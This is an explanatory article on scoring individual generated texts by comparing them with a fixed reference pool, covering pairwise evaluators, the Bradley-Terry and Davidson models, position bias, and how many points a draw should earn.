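# Scoring generated samples by comparing them with a reference pool

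## Why turn comparisons into a score for a single sample?

Scoring against a reference pool gives each generated text or image a quality score when the only available judgement is which of two items is better. Suppose a chatbot has written 2,000 replies to the same customer complaint, and a developer wants to score each one, perhaps to discard the worst 200 or to check whether longer replies are better. The developer has a program that compares two replies and reports that the first is better, the second is better, or neither is, but it cannot score a reply on its own. So the developer sets aside 50 other replies, uses the program to compare each of the 2,000 with each of the 50, and awards points for each win and each draw. A reply's score is its average over the 50 comparisons. Zhou and Xu (2020) scored 2,000 generated samples against 50 references this way in *Learning to Compare for Better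 Training and Evaluation*.

### Samples, references and anchors

Each of the 2,000 replies is a *sample*, meaning one generated item under evaluation. A sample can also be a story or an image. The *evaluator* judges the pairs. It can be a trained classifier, a large language model (LLM) that receives both samples along with a question about them, or a person. A *draw*, often called a "tie" in papers, is a verdict that neither sample is better. The 50 replies that the developer set aside are the *references*, which together form the *reference pool*. The pool is fixed, so every sample is compared with the same references.

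The *points rule* lists the points for a win, a draw and a loss, in that order, as in 3-1-0 or 1-½-0. The *pool score* is the average number of points a sample earns per comparison with the pool. A sample with 30 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses has a pool score of 2.0 under 3-1-0 and 0.7 under 1-½-0.

A reference here is an opponent that a sample earns points by beating, and it may be dull or wrong. The term can be confusing because in machine translation, for instance, a reference is usually a correct answer written by a person, and older metrics reward a translation for sharing words with it. Here, a sample earns no credit for resembling a reference, so one that copied a reference word for word should only draw with it.

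A better-known method than the pool uses an *anchor model*, whose answer to each prompt serves as the reference for all other models on that prompt. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both work this way (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). Each sample is compared only with the anchor's answer and gets one verdict, which is far too coarse to grade that sample. The verdicts become useful only after averaging over hundreds of prompts, and the average is a score for the model. A pool instead compares one sample with many others. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) falls between the two, comparing each answer with those of three anchor models, one weak, one medium and one strong.

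The anchor has one advantage over a shared pool, which is that both answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt. If the developer's 2,000 replies answered 2,000 different complaints, an evaluator using a shared pool would have to compare replies to different complaints, which is a stranger task.

### Why not ask for a rating?

Giving each sample a mark out of ten would take only one judgement per sample, 2,000 in all, and no reference pool, but the marks would be inconsistent.

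Researchers in educational testing have long known that some human raters are more severe than others, that some keep their scores near the middle of the scale, and that a rater's severity can change over weeks. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed the markers of an examination essay through five successive periods and found that their severity drifted towards the mean. Such rater effects can be large enough to hide real changes in quality. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw scores stopped rising when the stricter reviewer joined, but an analysis that adjusted for who was rating showed that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole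 period.

Language models also differ in how severely they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national school examination. The most severe and most lenient models were 219 points apart. All twelve correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so checking only the correlation would not have revealed this gap. Replacing a model with a newer version moved the marks by up to 133 points.

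A developer can correct for that kind of shift by re-marking some old essays and measuring the difference. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a worse case. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different, specific rationale for each. No correction to the scores can separate those proposals again, because their scores are identical.

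Milder clustering is common even when the version doesn't change. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. In the scientific domains of *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on forming hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the ratings on a five-point scale were 4.0 or higher. In Landesberg's experiment, separate ratings tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of replies. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, with ties allowed, only 3.9% were ties. Where the ratings tied but the study's own quality labels favoured one reply, the comparisons agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore detect many of the differences that were lost in the rating format.

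Comparisons can be more consistent than ratings partly because a severe evaluator is severe towards both samples in a pair, so the severity cancels. It does not cancel perfectly where draws are allowed, since evaluators can also differ in how readily they call one. People also tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927. Zhou and Xu tested this with human annotators, who rated 20 samples from 1 to 5 and compared another 20 with four references each. The number of wins determined each compared sample's score, which makes it a pool score with a pool of four. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for the ratings and 0.76 for the comparisons. However, the test used only 20 samples per condition, and the two sets contained different samples.

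Much of the remaining evidence is reported as rank correlations. A rank correlation ranges from 1, when two rankings of the same items are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks and had practising lawyers judge them. Comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scoring with a detailed rubric, and took less than half the time. But Spearman's coefficient is coarse with only three items, since swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Comparisons had a smaller lead in the share of pairs ordered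 as intended, at 0.669 against 0.542.

It is less clear how much of the advantage concerns the order of the samples and how much only the spacing of the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions to two LLM evaluators changed the scale of their scores but barely changed the order, with correlations above 0.9. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that, measured against human scores of research papers, comparing improved where the scores fell but not how they ordered the papers. In *Before the Action*, however, the two formats ranked models differently, with Kendall correlations from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on the domain. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.52 means that the two formats ordered about one pair of models in four differently, but it does not show which order is right.

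### What it costs to compare everything

If comparing is the better format, the thorough thing would be to compare every sample with every other. Each of n samples has n − 1 possible opponents, and each pairing counts once, so a complete set takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Against K references the count is nK. For the developer's 2,000 replies and 50 references:

| Design | Comparisons | At one second each |
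|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,999,000 | about 23 days |
| Pool of 50 | 100,000 | about 28 hours |

The gap widens with n. One more reply requires 2,000 further comparisons in the first design and 50 in the second. With K = 50, the two designs require the same number of comparisons at n = 101. For smaller batches, comparing all pairs requires fewer.

Anchor models are popular because they also reduce the number of comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 comparisons per evaluator to cover every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, but only 16,500 to compare each model with one anchor.

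A developer could also compare only a random selection of pairs among the 2,000 replies and estimate the remaining results statistically. This requires a model of how the quality of the replies affects the verdicts.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Assume that every sample has a *latent quality*, a position on a line that nobody observes. The Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two such positions. If sample A lies at a and sample B at b, then

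P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If A is at 1 and B is at 0, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The chance is the same with A at 5 and B at 4 because only the difference matters, so the zero of the line is arbitrary. Equal positions give A a 50% chance. A lead of 2 raises that to 88%, but no finite lead makes a win certain.

Statisticians mostly use the model to work backwards from a record of wins and losses to the positions that make this record most probable. Not every pair has to be compared, as long as the results link all the samples together, so a selection of pairs can stand in for the full 1,999,000.

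Two features of the basic model matter for scoring against a pool: it doesn't allow draws, and it can't represent *non-transitive preferences*, which fit no single ranking. For example, if an evaluator usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three points on a line can reproduce those preferences.

### Position bias

The model also assumes that the order of the samples doesn't matter, but many evaluators have a *position bias*, a tendency to favour the sample shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, found that this bias is often strong in language models. Their test, which is easy to repeat, presents every pair in both orders and counts how often the first position wins. Without a systematic bias, it wins half the time.

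The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. The evaluation with three anchor models does this, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½ in each order, so each pairing scores 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. An evaluator that always picks the first sample then scores every pairing ½, the same as two draws, so its bias favours neither sample, but its verdicts don't show which one is better.

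Averaging the results from both orders corrects a partial position bias very well, but not exactly. Suppose appearing first is worth half a unit of latent quality. If two samples are equal, each wins 62% of the time in first place and 38% in second, which averages to the correct 50%. A sample that is one unit better wins 82% of the time in first place and 62% in second. That averages to 72%, where an unbiased evaluator would give 73%, so averaging pulls clear contests slightly towards even. It also doubles the number of comparisons, from 100,000 to 200,000.

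### In what sense the score is absolute

Zhou and Xu turned to a pool because their evaluator judged pairs and "no absolute score is available" from it. The pool score is absolute in the limited sense that each sample gets one number, which doesn't depend on the other samples being evaluated. The developer can score a thousand replies today and another thousand next month, with the same pool and the same evaluator, and put the results in one list. A Bradley-Terry fit among the replies lacks this property, because new results can change every reply's position. The Elo system from chess also lacks it, because it updates ratings after every match. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out that Elo results also depend on the order of the matches.

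In every other sense the score is relative. A reply with latent quality 1 wins 73% of its comparisons against a pool whose references all have quality 0, but only 27% if they all have quality 2. The score also depends on the evaluator. A different language model, or a new version of the same one, may return different verdicts on the same pairs, and then all 2,000 replies need scoring again. Liusie and colleagues assessed only the ranks of their samples because scores "often only have relative meaning".

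A bad reply can therefore get a pool score of 0.7 if the 50 references are worse. *Calibration* gives the score a firmer meaning. This can involve choosing the reference points carefully, converting the score into latent quality, or matching it to human ratings.

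## How is the score computed, and how well did it first work?

Zhou and Xu devised the procedure for open-ended writing, where one prompt has many good answers. The usual automatic measures work poorly for such writing. BLEU counts the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written answer, so a good reply in different words gets a low score. Perplexity measures how improbable human-written text is under a model, which is only indirect evidence about the text the model writes. Zhou and Xu instead trained a classifier to compare two texts, and then needed a way to turn its comparisons into scores.

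### Training the evaluator

The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often adapt to sort texts into categories. Zhou and Xu fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of a single task. It takes two texts and classifies the first as better than, worse than, or indistinguishable in quality from the second.

Training a classifier like this takes many pairs of texts with known verdicts. Zhou and Xu produced most of these pairs without human judges. They assumed that human-written text is better than machine-written text, and that two texts are indistinguishable in quality if both are human-written or both are machine-written. They also saved copies of the text generators during training, called checkpoints, and assumed that later checkpoints produce better text than earlier ones. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, since people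 sometimes write badly and a half-trained model sometimes produces a good sentence, but a classifier can still learn from the labels if they are right often enough. Zhou and Xu could then fine-tune the classifier on a small number of real human preferences.

Without the checkpoint pairs, the classifier might learn nothing about quality. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts from one checkpoint. They form 1,000,000 mixed pairs, in which the human text is labelled better, and 999,000 pairs of two human texts or two machine texts, all labelled as draws. A classifier could get every label right by detecting which texts a machine wrote, and it would then be useless for comparing two machine-written stories. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, trained a similar classifier and added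 pairs of texts from early and late in training to avoid this problem. They also labelled each mixed pair in both orders, "better" with the human text first and "worse" with it second, so that the classifier has no reason to favour either position.

### From verdicts to a score

For each task, Zhou and Xu drew 50 machine-generated texts as references. They compared every sample with all 50 and averaged the points under the 3-1-0 rule.

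Suppose a chatbot is told that someone has just moved to a new town and knows nobody, and it replies, "That can be hard. There's a running club on Saturdays, if you like running." The references are replies from the same task, though to other remarks. The scoring might go like this:

| Reference | Verdict on the sample | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I don't know." | better | 3 | 3 |
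| 2. "The train leaves at six, so let's eat first." | indistinguishable | 1 | 4 |
| 3. "I am am fine thank." | better | 3 | 7 |
| 4. "Congratulations! You must have worked hard for it." | worse | 0 | 7 |
| 5. "It is a good idea, I like it." | indistinguishable | 1 | 8 |
| 6 to 50 | 12 better, 25 indistinguishable, 8 worse | 61 | 69 |

The sample has 14 wins, 27 draws and 9 losses, so its total is 3 × 14 + 27 = 69 points. Its pool score is 69/50 = 1.38, on a scale from 0 to 3. If one of the draws had been a win, the score would have been 1.42.

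In Zhou and Xu's small experiment, human annotators agreed more when comparing samples than when rating them. Each sample's number of wins against the four references, from 0 to 4, became a score from 1 to 5. Both formats therefore produced scores on a five-point scale, so a coarser scale cannot explain the better agreement. But agreement only measures consistency, and annotators who all preferred longer texts would also agree with one another.

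### Agreement with human ratings

The main test of the automatic version used 2,000 samples, some of them stories and others replies in a dialogue, with human ratings from 1 to 5. Zhou and Xu measured how well different methods reproduced the order of the human ratings. Besides the pool score, they tried skill rating, a method borrowed from chess, and ADEM, an earlier program for scoring dialogue. The Spearman correlations were:

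| Method | Stories | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pool score | 0.389 | 0.461 |
| Skill rating of each sample | 0.392 | 0.473 |
| ADEM | 0.162 | 0.353 |

The pool score clearly beat ADEM but was still a rough guide to any one sample. If pool scores and human ratings both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.389 means the story people rated higher also has the higher pool score in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For dialogue, the figure is about 66%.

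ADEM was also not a very strong baseline. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained it on human ratings of Twitter replies, from a set of 4,104. It scores a reply by comparing it with the conversation so far and with a human-written reply, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.428 in their own test. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found that reversing the order of the words in a text could distort its scores. ADEM was designed for dialogue, which may partly explain why it did so badly on stories. The pool score's lead of about 0.11 on dialogue is therefore better evidence than its much larger lead on stories, but neither is a lead over a strong method.

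An outside test was less favourable. Gu, Wu and Yu (2021), in *Perception Score*, ran Zhou and Xu's evaluator on five datasets and checked how well it ranked text generators. Perplexity did better on four. On dialogue, the correlation was 0.364 for the evaluator and 0.496 for perplexity. On short stories, it was 0.331 for the evaluator and 0.638 for perplexity.

Gu and colleagues used a different human measure, the share of a generator's texts that people judged at least as good as a human-written one, so this isn't a direct replication. They also don't state whether they used the pool score or skill rating, and they were introducing their own metric, which came first on all five datasets. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that the 2020 correlations would hold for other generators and human judgements.

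All these figures are out of date, since today's evaluators are far more capable than a fine-tuned BERT. For dialogue, *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between language models' judgements and people's.

Single stories remain difficult to rate. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared ratings by Gemini-3-Flash with the median of three human annotators on 200 stories and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.44. This is only slightly higher than the earlier 0.389, though the stories and criteria were different. People did no better, with an average correlation of 0.40 between each annotator and the median of the other two. When people disagree this much about what they are rating, even an excellent evaluator can't reach a correlation close to 1 with their ratings.

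Other recent work on stories has found similar results. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's ratings of human-written stories had a Kendall correlation with people's ratings of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), language models' ratings agree well with people's for ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories.

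### Skill rating

Skill rating estimates each player's strength from its wins and losses, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to tournaments between image generators and discriminators, which are programs trained to tell generated images from real ones. A generator won when a discriminator misjudged an image.

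Olsson and colleagues also computed each generator's plain win rate over a fixed set of discriminators, which is similar to a pool score. They found it simple and often adequate, but it counts every match equally, so it misleads when some players face easier opponents than others. When they left out the matches between generators and discriminators from distant stages of training, the win rate no longer tracked the generators' progress, while skill rating still did.

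Zhou and Xu adapted a rating system called Glicko-2. The older Elo system treats all ratings as equally precise. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, set out to fix this weakness by recording how uncertain each rating is. A surprising result then changes an uncertain rating more than a well-established one.

The basic calculation compares each result with the expected one. If the uncertainty of the opponent's rating is negligible, a player rated r has an expected score against an opponent rated s of

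E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r − s)/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with about 174 rating points to one unit of latent quality. After the match, the player's rating changes in proportion to the actual score minus E. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, E is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a win exceeds E by 0.91 and a draw, scored as ½, exceeds it by 0.41. Against an opponent rated 400 points lower, E is about 0.91, so a draw falls short by 0.41. Under 3-1-0 scoring, by contrast, a draw earns one point against any opponent.

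The Glicko family of rating systems can handle draws, although Zhou and Xu describe conventional rating systems as unable to do so. Glickman's formulas in *Glicko-Boost*, an extension of the original system, score each game as 0, 0.5 or 1.

For individual samples, skill rating gained almost nothing (0.003 on stories and 0.012 on dialogue). This is probably because skill rating corrects for some samples facing easier opponents than others, and here every sample is compared with the same 50 references.

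### Ranking whole models

The gap was much wider when Zhou and Xu ranked the models that had written the samples. One way to do this is to average the pool scores of all the samples from each model. The other is to let the models play one another: two models respond to the same input, the classifier compares the responses, and the result updates both models' ratings. The correlations with human judgement were:

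| Method | Stories | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average pool score | 0.473 | 0.634 |
| Skill rating of each model | 0.612 | 0.764 |

Both methods did better here than on individual samples, as expected, since averaging over many samples cancels some of the errors. But a developer who only wanted to know which model was best had good reason to choose skill rating.

It's hard to tell from the experiment why skill rating won. Weighting results by the strength of the opponent may have helped. But the skill-rating matches also compared texts that responded to the same input, while the pool used one set of references for the whole task. The classifier may have been more accurate when the inputs matched. If so, the pool method did worse because of its choice of references, not because it averaged points.

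Zhou and Xu also tested a classifier without the draw option. The correlation for skill rating of dialogue models fell from 0.764 to 0.557, a drop larger than the gap between the two methods in the table. Zhou, Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used their classifier to train a text generator. Without the draw option, the perplexity of the generated image captions, measured by a separate language model, rose from 231 to 292 (lower is better).

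Forcing a winner makes the classifier guess on close pairs. It also removes pairs labelled as draws from training, which changes what the classifier can learn. Either effect could explain the fall. Neither experiment involved the pool score, so they support having a draw option but not making a draw worth one point.

### Gaps in the evidence

Zhou and Xu tested no points rule other than 3-1-0. In the companion work on training, Zhou and colleagues gave a generator a reward for a win, nothing for a draw and a penalty for a loss. Subtracting one point from every result under 3-1-0 gives 2, 0 and −1, which has the same pattern and leaves the order of the samples unchanged. But Zhou and colleagues tuned their values by experiment and changed them during training, so their work doesn't support 3-1-0 in particular either.

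Zhou and Xu also used only one pool per task. They didn't vary the number of references from 50 or try stronger, weaker or human-written ones. The correlations of 0.389 and 0.461 therefore come from one combination of classifier, points rule and pool, and they don't show how much each part contributed.

Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. Zhou and Xu give the number of samples per model as 20 in one place and 100 in another. They also say the pool and 10,000 skill-rating matches take "roughly the same" amount of work, although comparing each of 2,000 samples with 50 references takes 100,000 comparisons.

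A more basic problem is that Zhou and Xu don't explain how the texts in a comparison can share a context, such as the same story prompt or the same conversation, as they say the texts do. They use the same references for a whole task, so most of the references must respond to some other prompt. In the invented example above, "Congratulations! You must have worked hard for it" is an excellent reply to news of a promotion but an odd one to somebody lonely in a new town. Whether it should beat the reply about the running club depends on which remark the evaluator is given, and on whether it is given the same remark for both replies. An evaluator given no context can reward fluent, lively sentences but can't tell whether a reply fits the conversation.

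The training labels may also make the classifier predict draws too often. The samples and references were all machine-written, and the automatic labels treat two machine texts from the same checkpoint as a draw. The classifier learns from pairs from different checkpoints that one machine text can beat another, but mainly when one generator had much more training. Two texts from fully trained generators look more like the pairs labelled as draws.

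Frequent draws would bring the scores close together. If 45 of a sample's 50 comparisons are draws, its score falls between 0.90, if it loses the other five, and 1.20, if it wins them all. If every sample drew that often, the whole batch would fall within a tenth of the scale, and each sample's rank would depend on about five verdicts. The other 45 comparisons would still have to be run but would add hardly any information.

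## How many points should a draw be worth?

When draws make up much of a sample's record, the points for a draw can decide its rank. Three rules are common. The 3-1-0 rule comes from football, and the 1-½-0 rule, which treats a draw as half a win, comes from chess. The 1-1-0 rule counts a draw as a full win, so the average score is the share of "wins or ties" that some AI companies report in their announcements.

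In 1981, English football changed from 2-1-0, which is the chess rule doubled, to 3-1-0 so that teams would stop playing for draws. Teams can respond to that incentive by attacking more, but a scoring rule can't change a reply that has already been written. The football argument therefore gives no reason to use 3-1-0 for scoring texts, unless the scores will also be used to train the program that writes them.

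### The three rules on the same results

For a sample with W wins and D draws, the total under 3-1-0 is

3W + D = 3(W + D/2) − D/2.

With W wins and D draws, the half-point rule gives a total of W + D/2. The 3-1-0 rule gives 3W + D. Dividing by three only changes the scale and gives W + D/3, so 3-1-0 is the half-point rule with a penalty of a sixth of a point per draw. The 1-1-0 rule gives W + D, a bonus of half a point per draw, so it is three times as far from the half-point rule as 3-1-0 is.

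Suppose two of the developer's replies have these results against the 50 references:

| | Wins | Draws | Losses | 3-1-0 | 1-½-0 | 1-1-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 20 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 25 | 30 |
| Reply B | 15 | 22 | 13 | 67 | 26 | 37 |

Reply A is ahead under 3-1-0 and behind under the other two rules. If a win is worth 1 and a draw v, A has 20 + 10v points and B has 15 + 22v, so A leads when v is below 5/12, or about 0.42. Under 3-1-0, v is 1/3.

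Both the 3-point lead and the 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. If the 50 comparisons are independent, the difference between the two totals has a standard error of about 13 points under 3-1-0 and 4 under 1-½-0. The gap of 12 draws is harder to attribute to chance because its standard error is only about 4.5. The only clear difference between the replies is how often they draw, and the points rule turns that into a difference in score.

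### What an average sample earns

A sample is at parity with the pool if it wins as often as it loses. If d is its draw rate, it wins a share (1 − d)/2 of its comparisons and loses the same share. Its score is then

- ½ under 1-½-0, whatever d is
- 3(1 − d)/2 + d = 1.5 − 0.5d under 3-1-0
- (1 − d)/2 + d = 0.5 + 0.5d under 1-1-0.

An evaluator that declares more draws therefore lowers an average sample's 3-1-0 score, even if the text hasn't changed. An average sample scores 1.48 when 3.9% of comparisons are draws, as they were with GPT-5 in Landesberg's experiment, and 1.20 when 60% are. A developer who switched evaluators and saw the average score fall by that much might think the chatbot had got worse.

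The same effect can make a single score misleading. The reply about the running club had 14 wins, 27 draws and 9 losses, for a pool score of 1.38. It did better than the pool, because parity is 1.23 at a draw rate of 54%, but its score looks below average on a scale from 0 to 3. Under the half-point rule it scores 0.55, which is visibly above ½.

More draws can raise some 3-1-0 scores. Turning a win into a draw subtracts two points, while turning a loss into a draw adds one, so a weak sample's score rises if draws replace more than twice as many of its losses as its wins. Under the half-point rule, the two changes are the same size, so extra draws pull good and bad samples towards the middle in the same way.

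### Davidson's model

One way to enter draws in the Bradley-Terry model is to count each as half a win and half a loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) says that this can work well for estimating strengths, although it breaks the model's assumption that each comparison has only two outcomes. This method also can't predict how often two samples will draw.

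In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added the draw as a third outcome. If sample A has latent quality a and sample B has latent quality b, the chances that A wins, draws and loses are in the proportions

eᵃ : ν e^((a + b)/2) : eᵇ.

Dividing each term by the sum of all three gives the probabilities. The number ν (nu) describes how readily the evaluator declares a draw. Whelan and Klein (2021) note in *Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* that two equal samples draw with probability ν/(2 + ν). With ν = 1, equal samples draw one third of the time, and a sample with a lead of 1 wins 51% of the time, draws 31% and loses 19%. It wins 73% of the comparisons that aren't draws, the same share as in the Bradley-Terry model.

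Davidson's model supports the half-point rule for a reason that is easy to see in the formula. The best-fitting qualities maximise the probability of the whole record, which is a product with one term per comparison. In the numerators of those terms, each win contributes a factor eᵃ, each draw a factor e^(a/2), and each loss nothing that involves a. Together they give e^(a(W + D/2)), with the half-point total in the exponent. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives

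W + D/2 = the sum, over all references, of P(win) + ½P(draw).

So the best-fitting quality is the one at which the expected half-point total equals the actual one. Butler and Whelan give this result for a whole league of teams. In a pool, every sample has the same opponents, so the expected total is the same increasing function of a for each one. A higher half-point total therefore means a higher fitted quality, and the developer can rank the 2,000 replies by their totals without fitting anything.

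### When the rules agree

If the evaluator is equally ready to declare a draw for every sample, the choice of rule makes no difference to the expected order. Let a win be worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw v. The expected score against one reference is

P(win) + v P(draw) = (1 − v) P(win) + v (1 − P(loss)).

A better sample wins more often and loses less often, so both terms on the right increase with quality for any v strictly between 0 and 1. At v = 0 or v = 1 one term vanishes and the other still increases. This holds for each reference separately, so it also holds for the whole pool, even if some references draw more often than others.

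Two rules can then disagree only through chance, or because samples of the same quality draw at different rates.

The 3-1-0 rule adds little noise compared with the half-point rule. In Davidson's model, when two samples are evenly matched, a small improvement in one turns some of its losses into wins and leaves the draw rate d almost unchanged. The number of draws then gives no information about which sample is better, so any draw value other than ½ only adds noise. The variance of one result is (1 − d)/4 under the half-point rule, and a draw value of v adds (v − ½)²d(1 − d). To reach the same precision, the developer must increase the number of comparisons by a fraction d/9 under 3-1-0 and d under 1-1-0. With a draw rate of 36%, a developer who needs 50 references under the half-point rule would need 52 under 3-1-0 and 68 under 1-1-0.

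Different draw rates are the bigger problem. Butler and Whelan cite a 1990 study of chess in which some players drew more than others, even after allowing for the strength of their opponents. Replies may differ in the same way. "I'm sorry to hear that" might draw with half the pool, while a reply with firm advice wins or loses. Butler and Whelan describe a version of Davidson's model in which each competitor has its own ν, and the draw term for a pair uses the geometric mean of their two ν values. Fitting this version requires each competitor's number of draws as well as its points.

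Suppose all the references have latent quality 0, and a reply has quality 1 but draws very often, with a combined ν of 4. It wins 26% of its comparisons, draws 64% and loses 10%. Under 3-1-0 it scores 1.43, so it ranks below an average reply that never draws, which scores 1.50. Under the half-point rule it scores 0.58, which is above the average reply's 0.50. But the half-point rule can also rank a better reply lower, because a reply of quality 0.5 that never draws scores 0.62.

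Ignoring draws would fix this case, because the reply wins 73% of its decisive comparisons whatever ν is. But only about 18 of its 50 comparisons are decisive, so the result would be much noisier.

### A model that fits 3-1-0

Statisticians have also built models in which a draw is worth exactly a third of a win. These models rely on a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the data's information about a model's unknown quantities. In the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed set of matches, the teams' numbers of wins are sufficient, so it doesn't matter which opponents each team beat. In Davidson's model, the teams' point totals, with a draw counted as half a win, are sufficient together with the overall number of draws.

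Hamilton and Firth (2021), in *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union*, work in the opposite direction. They take a points rule as given and look for a model in which the points totals are sufficient. They require each team's expected points to equal its actual points, and among all the sets of probabilities that satisfy this, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the requirement. If team i has strength πᵢ, the chance of a result that gives i a points and j b points is then proportional to πᵢᵃπⱼᵇ. For 3-1-0, the win, draw and loss are in the proportions

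πᵢ³ : ρ πᵢ πⱼ : πⱼ³,

where ρ controls how common draws are.

Hamilton and Firth credit the 3-1-0 version to earlier work by David Firth, who used a model of this kind to adjust football tables for the strength of each team's opponents. In *How well are Premier League teams really doing?* (2016), he ranked Hull, with 6 points from three matches, above Chelsea and Manchester City, with 9 each, because Hull had played stronger teams. Samples in a pool don't need this adjustment, so their 3-1-0 totals already give the model's order.

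The catch is that the 3-1-0 model assumes equally strong samples draw less often the stronger they are. If two samples both have strength π, they draw with probability ρ/(2π + ρ). With ρ = 1, that is half the time at strength ½, a third at strength 1, and a fifth at strength 2. In Davidson's model, equally strong samples draw equally often whatever their strength. The 3-1-0 model therefore fits an evaluator that declares more draws between bad samples than between good ones. A draw is then a slight sign of weakness, so it earns less than half a win.

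An evaluator might declare draws mostly between bad replies if it rates all broken replies as equally useless. It might instead declare draws mostly between good replies because it detects no fault in either, in which case a draw should earn more than half a win. The developer can check by running all 1,225 comparisons among the 50 references and seeing whether the draws are mostly near the bottom or the top of the ranking.

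The same construction produces a model for other points rules too, so the existence of such a model isn't an argument for 3-1-0. Hamilton and Firth say that they don't assess the merits of different rules. Whelan and Klein consider only rules where the two sides' points always add up to the same total. They leave out football's rule because it awards three points in total for a decisive match and two for a draw.

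### Slight wins and big wins

An evaluator can also report how much better a sample is. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for chatbots, uses GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers on 1,024 tasks from real conversations with those of three baseline models, one strong, one medium and one weak. An answer earns +1 if it is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a draw, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. Llama 3 70B, for example, averaged −0.19 against GPT-4-Turbo, +0.32 against Claude 3 Haiku and +0.50 against Llama 2 70B, so its overall score, the mean of the three, was +0.21.

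Adding 1 to these points and dividing by 2 gives 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0, which is the half-point rule with two extra values, ¾ and ¼. The extra values can change whether a sample scores above or below parity. For example, a reply that is much better than 10 references, slightly worse than 12 and level with 28 scores +4 in total, which is above parity. With only three verdicts, it has 10 wins and 12 losses, which is below parity.

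The value of a slight win, like that of a draw, is a choice. Similarly, many ice hockey leagues give three points for an ordinary win, two for an overtime win, one for an overtime loss and none for an ordinary loss. Whelan and Klein extended Davidson's model to this rule by giving an overtime win two thirds of the weight of a full win in the formula. Expected and actual points then match, as they do for draws. The same formula would work for WildBench's values, with one more parameter for how common slight verdicts are.

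In WildBench, Lin and colleagues also turn a slight win into a draw if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, because language models tend to rate longer answers higher. These draws penalize length and don't mean that the answers are equally good. With WildBench's points, the longer answer loses half a point and the shorter one gains half a point. Under 3-1-0, the longer answer would lose two points and the shorter one would gain only one.

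The length rule made little difference to how closely WildBench scores matched people's votes. Lin and colleagues compared the scores of 14 models with their May 2024 ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers. The Pearson correlation was 0.973 without the rule and 0.976 with a limit of 500 characters, while the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974. These figures are long out of date, and they concern whole models, where averaging hides most of the effect of any one verdict.

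### Where draws come from

An evaluator's draws can have at least three causes, which all look the same in the record. The two samples may be equally good. The evaluator may be unable to tell which is better. Or it may pick whichever sample comes first, so its verdicts disagree when the developer swaps the order.

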